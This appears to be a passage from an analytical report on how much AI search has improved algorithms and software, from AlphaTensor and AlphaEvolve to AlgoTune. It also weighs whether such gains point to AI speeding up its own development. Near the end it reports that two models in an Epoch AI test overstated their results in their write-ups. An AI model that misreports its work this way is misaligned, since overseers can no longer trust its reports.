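OpenAI gave such a figure for its next, much larger release. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 research problems, and in October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 series of related results. By November 25, after OpenAI had added its proof that ω is exactly 9/4, the collection had grown to 730 manuscripts in 375 series, according to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The number of series was then about 9.4% of the number of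 problems attempted.

The share of questions that the model fully answered is probably lower. A series can contain a main result, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems in the October release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The fully solved ones come to about 234, or 6% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate may depend heavily on which questions the company counts.

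The proof about matrix multiplication is correct however many other questions the model failed to answer, but those failures weaken any inference from that result to other mature problems. Picking one of the most dramatic successes out of 4,000 attempts exaggerates how much room for improvement a typical problem has. The 9.4% is also not an estimate of how many mature problems have much room for improvement, because many of the questions did not ask for a better algorithm or construction, and the model may have failed on problems where a better one exists.

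## How much computing time do the gains save, and what do they say about AI improving its own software?

AI search has made some heavily used programs 20% to 30% faster, but the measured savings for whole systems are closer to 1%. Gains of this size are not enough to tell whether AI will speed up its own development, because that depends on how much research effort each gain takes, which developers rarely publish.

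### AlphaTensor's schemes on two chips

When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for speed, they timed each correct 4×4 scheme on a chip and included the result in the score. The test multiplied two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each divided into 16 blocks of 2,048×2,048. It applied the scheme once, to the blocks, and used ordinary matrix multiplication for the products of individual blocks.

The table gives the results for the Nvidia V100, a graphics chip, and Google's TPU v2. A 10% speed-up means the chip does 10% more work in the same time, so the same work takes about 9% less time. The AlphaTensor figures appear in *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

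| Chip | Strassen, two levels, against standard method | AlphaTensor against standard method | AlphaTensor against Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | about 4.2% | 8.5% | about 4% |
| TPU v2 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 3.5% |

Strassen's method from 1969 would therefore have given about half of the speed-up on the V100 and almost two-thirds on the TPU. In a mailing-list discussion, Brown (2022) recalled earlier work in which Strassen's method ran more than 10% faster than the standard method on ordinary processors, a gain as large as AlphaTensor's total gain on the TPU.

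The speed-ups tend to grow with matrix size. At 20,480×20,480 on the TPU, the same AlphaTensor scheme ran 13.9% faster than the standard method, and Strassen's ran 8.4% faster.

### Why 23% fewer multiplications saved only 8% of the time

Strassen's method and AlphaTensor's schemes both use 49 block products instead of 64, or 23% fewer. This would make them 31% faster if only the products took time, but additions cancel most of that gain.

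A rough calculation from the V100's rated speeds shows how the additions use up most of the time saved. Multiplying two 2,048×2,048 blocks takes about 1.09 milliseconds. Adding two blocks takes far less arithmetic, but the chip has to read both from memory and write the sum back. This moves about 50 megabytes and takes about 0.056 milliseconds, 5% of the time for a product. Using two levels of Strassen's method avoids 15 products, which saves 16.4 milliseconds, but its 198 additions take 11.1 milliseconds if each reads and writes memory separately. The net saving is 5.3 milliseconds out of 70, a speed-up of about 8%. The measured speed-up was only about half of that.

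AlphaTensor's schemes use even more additions than Strassen's, yet they ran faster. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this to the compiler, XLA, which could fuse the schemes' operations efficiently. Fusing means doing several operations in one pass over memory. For example, adding five blocks takes four additions. If the chip does them one at a time, it moves 12 blocks to or from memory. A fused version reads five blocks and writes one, so it moves only six. AlphaTensor found the faster schemes from timings alone, with no other information about the hardware.

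This also explains why the gains did not carry over well between chips. The schemes tuned for the V100 and the TPU have the same number of block products, so they differ mainly in their additions and in how well the compiler can group them. How much those additions slow the computation depends on how fast a chip moves data compared with how fast it multiplies. *Some thought on AlphaTensor* (2022) makes a similar point, that the fastest code exploits a chip's way of reusing data, and that the two kinds of chip have very different designs. The V100 also worked with 32-bit numbers, while the TPU worked with 16-bit numbers, which take half as much memory.

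Schemes of this kind do even worse on newer chips. Based on the rated speeds of an Nvidia H200 with 16-bit numbers, adding two blocks should take about 30% as long as multiplying them. Without fusing, the 198 additions would take about four times as long as the 15 products they save, so Strassen's method would be slower than the standard one at this size.

The best scheme can also depend on matrix size. Fawzi and colleagues tuned one scheme for 8,192×8,192 matrices on the TPU and a second for 16,384×16,384 matrices. At the larger size, the second scheme was 13.5% faster than the standard method and the first was 11.2% faster. At the smaller size, the first was 10.3% faster and the second was 9.0% faster.

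Gains of a few per cent are hard to measure. When Fawzi and colleagues timed one scheme repeatedly on V100 chips using standard practice, its apparent speed-up over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the chips kept changing their clock speed. They then timed Strassen's method and the new scheme in turn and compared the two, which removed much of the noise. For the final figures they also fixed the V100's clock speed.

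Faster schemes can also be less accurate. Brown quotes two numbers that determine how large the rounding errors can get, and lower is better for both. Two levels of Strassen's method score 24 and 144. AlphaTensor's schemes range from 23 to 39 on the first number and from 136 to 1,046 on the second. At least one of them was slightly better than Strassen's on both, although AlphaTensor was not rewarded for accuracy.

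### AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google

AlphaEvolve's engineering results come from software and hardware that Google uses at scale. The table lists the results as Novikov and colleagues report them. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words in a text to each other.

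| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Gain on that part | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernels for training Gemini | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention kernel for running a model | 32% faster | not published |
| Code that runs before and after that kernel | 15% faster | not published |
| Job scheduling in data centres | – | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
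| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | some unnecessary bits removed | not published |

In the Gemini kernels, AlphaEvolve changed only the tiling, which is how the program cuts large matrices into pieces that fit in the chip's fast memory. Neither this gain nor the others came from a new way to multiply matrices. When the chip multiplies two 128×128 tiles, it uses each number it has loaded 128 times. With 256×256 tiles, it uses each number 256 times, but the tiles take up four times as much fast memory. The best tiling depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip and the surrounding operations.

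AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that picks tile sizes for any shape. It tuned the rule on half of the shapes that Google's engineers used, and the researchers tested it on the other half. The 23% is the average improvement over a rule that experts had designed by hand.

The 23% kernel speedup cut training time by only 1% because the kernels took up only about 5% of that time. If a kernel takes a share *f* of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, it saves *f* − *f*/1.23, or 18.7% of *f*. Setting this equal to 1% of training time gives *f* = 5.3%. If "23% speedup" instead means 23% less time, *f* is 4.3%. Even infinitely fast kernels would have saved only about 5% of training time. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also explains why AlphaDev's reported speed gains shrank from up to 70% for five elements to about 1.7% for more than 250,000.

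The attention speed-up also applies to only part of a model's running time. Novikov and colleagues put it at up to 32.5% in the public announcement. If attention took, for illustration, a fifth of the running time, the whole model would take about 5% less time. AlphaEvolve got this gain by changing code that a compiler had already optimized and that engineers do not normally edit. It compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version is correct for all inputs.

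### How Google recovered 0.7% of its computing capacity

The scheduling result is related to the bin packing rules that FunSearch evolved. Jobs arrive one at a time, and Google's scheduler, Borg, has to put each on a machine with enough free processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, it cannot accept more jobs, and whatever it has left of the other goes unused.

AlphaEvolve's rule is short enough to work through by hand. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

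−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score is the rule's first choice. The last two terms are smallest when *c* equals *m*, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.25, and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.125, and the score is about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine. The second would have had 2 cores and 56 gigabytes left, and most of that memory might have gone unused.

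The researchers developed the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on newer ones, then introduced it throughout Google's data centres. Measurements after the launch matched the simulation, and by May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year. This makes the 0.7% figure better evidence than a benchmark score. Google has not published how much capacity was stranded before the launch, so outsiders can't tell what share of the possible saving the rule achieved.

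By contrast, a real improvement to a TPU circuit may have saved nothing. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already optimized, but other design tools later in the process independently found the same change.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1% saving in training time. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from several months to days. The announcement gives the original time as "weeks", so the size of this saving is uncertain.

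### Speed-ups of other software

AI has made larger gains on software that experts have tuned less heavily for a single purpose. In *AlgoTune*, a benchmark of 120 numerical tasks, language models try to write faster replacements for reference programs, many of which use popular Python libraries such as SciPy, scikit-learn and CVXPY. The benchmark's own agent, AlgoTuner, achieved an average speed-up of 1.58 times. The models relied on surface-level optimizations and did not discover new algorithms.

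The score is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups, according to Epoch AI, which tracks a version with 154 tasks. A few very large speed-ups therefore raise it only slightly. If a model made one task in ten 100 times as fast and left the other nine unchanged, the ordinary average would be 10.9, but the harmonic mean would be 1.11. A score of 1.58 means that tasks take 37% less time on average.

The AlgoTune speedup is far larger than the 1% for Gemini's training, but the two figures measure different things. AlgoTune times a single task, which is like timing one kernel. A library function has to serve many users and kinds of input, so a program written for one task can probably save time by leaving out steps that other users need.

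GSO, another benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, is built from improvements that programmers made to real software packages. A model receives the code from before the improvement and succeeds if it reaches at least 95% of the programmer's speed-up. A high score would show that AI can do this kind of engineering, but not that it can find gains people have missed.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a test on a whole software project. Gemini 4 Argon worked unattended for 11 hours on Google's framework for building AI agents, the Agent Development Kit, which has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 tests. The model cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster. Engineers accepted two of its optimizations and rejected four.

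Those gains also apply only to parts of a larger process. An AI agent usually spends most of its time waiting for a language model to respond, so a complete session probably became only slightly faster. The framework is also recent, so nobody had spent decades optimizing it.

### The feedback parameter

In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software, the better software would do research faster, and progress would accelerate. Diminishing returns work against this, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The feedback parameter, usually written *r*, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where doubling efficiency means getting the same result from half the computing.

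Software efficiency *S* grows in proportion to *E*^*r*, where *E* is cumulative effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that research speed is proportional to *S*. Each doubling of *E* then takes twice as much effort as the one before, but the research goes 2^*r* times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

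| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster, and if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. With *r* = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so *r* has to fall at some point as software approaches its limits. Progress would also be slower than in the table if people still had to do part of the research, or if experiments needed more computing than the chips could supply.

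*r* depends on both the size of a gain and the added effort it took. A 1% gain in efficiency implies an *r* of about 2 if it took 0.5% more cumulative effort, but only 0.1 if it took 10% more. The Gemini kernels took days of automated experiments, which suggests that the added effort was small. But a single success is not a fair sample, because cumulative effort also includes the projects that failed.

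Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's gains for its own infrastructure and models "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months. Even if each round took only one month and cut training time by 1%, training efficiency would take almost six years to double. A rapid feedback loop would require much larger gains, or many such gains at the same time.

### Are classical algorithms a guide to AI training?

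Classical algorithms are good evidence in some ways because their tasks stay the same. A program that sorts numbers in 2026 has to produce the same output as one from 1969, so researchers can compare results over decades. For some problems they can also prove how much improvement is possible, whereas nobody has a comparable limit for the efficiency of AI training.

AI training also relies heavily on these algorithms, since it spends a lot of its time multiplying matrices. If AI can make matrix multiplication kernels only slightly faster, that limits how much it can speed up training without changing the training method. The AlgoTune result is another reason for caution, because if models mostly tune existing code and rarely invent new algorithms, they may do the same with training code.

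The main objection is that researchers can change the task when they improve a training method, because the method only has to produce a good model, while a matrix multiplication program must return the right product. They can choose different data, a different network or a different objective, and can skip computations that turn out not to matter. They have also worked on modern language models for years rather than decades, so more large improvements probably remain to be found.

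In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that past returns to research on AI algorithms suggest the feedback from AI improving its own software could overcome diminishing returns. Novikov and colleagues expect AI search to make more discoveries of practical value as people build more automatic evaluators.

Training methods are harder to search than classical algorithms, even if they have more room for improvement, because they are harder to evaluate. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but testing a training method may take a long and expensive run, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

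Experts also disagree about the wider trend. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration may be coming. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Gains on classical algorithms are a reasonable guide to gains in the kernels that training runs on, but a poor guide to gains in training methods. Lowering the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4 was a large gain on a classical problem, but it saved no computing time, so it is not an example of AI making its own software faster.

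### Direct evidence from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organizational investment.

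This was despite Google DeepMind's heavy use of AI for programming. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, according to the company's safety report on the model, cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

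Amdahl's law applies to research teams too. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it three times as fast. The whole project then takes only 20% less time. The rest of the work is planning, waiting for experiments and checking the AI's work, and checking may take longer as AI writes more.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, sounded more optimistic in an interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

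The two statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster than the earlier trend, especially if improvements are getting harder to find. The interview came several weeks after the report, so the situation may have changed. But the October statement is based on a measured index, which is stronger evidence than frequent releases, because a company can release models faster for many reasons. Google's parent company also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which could explain much of the progress by itself.

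*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested more directly whether AI can invent a training method. Models had to find one as good as a recent human method that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task. The test covers a single invention, so it cannot show how often AI would succeed across the field, but it suggests that coming up with new methods was still harder for these models than tuning code.

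The strongest sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. OpenAI published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as models and datasets grow, would suggest a slowdown.

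The loss figures are good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but alone they do not show how much of the change is due to AI. More computing, better data and ideas from human researchers could all have contributed. OpenAI described the largest effect as still to come, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Faster progress also doesn't by itself imply a high *r*. If software efficiency began to double seven times as often because cumulative research effort, including work done by AI, also began to double seven times as often, *r* would not change. Estimating *r* would require a record of research effort as well as the record of loss.
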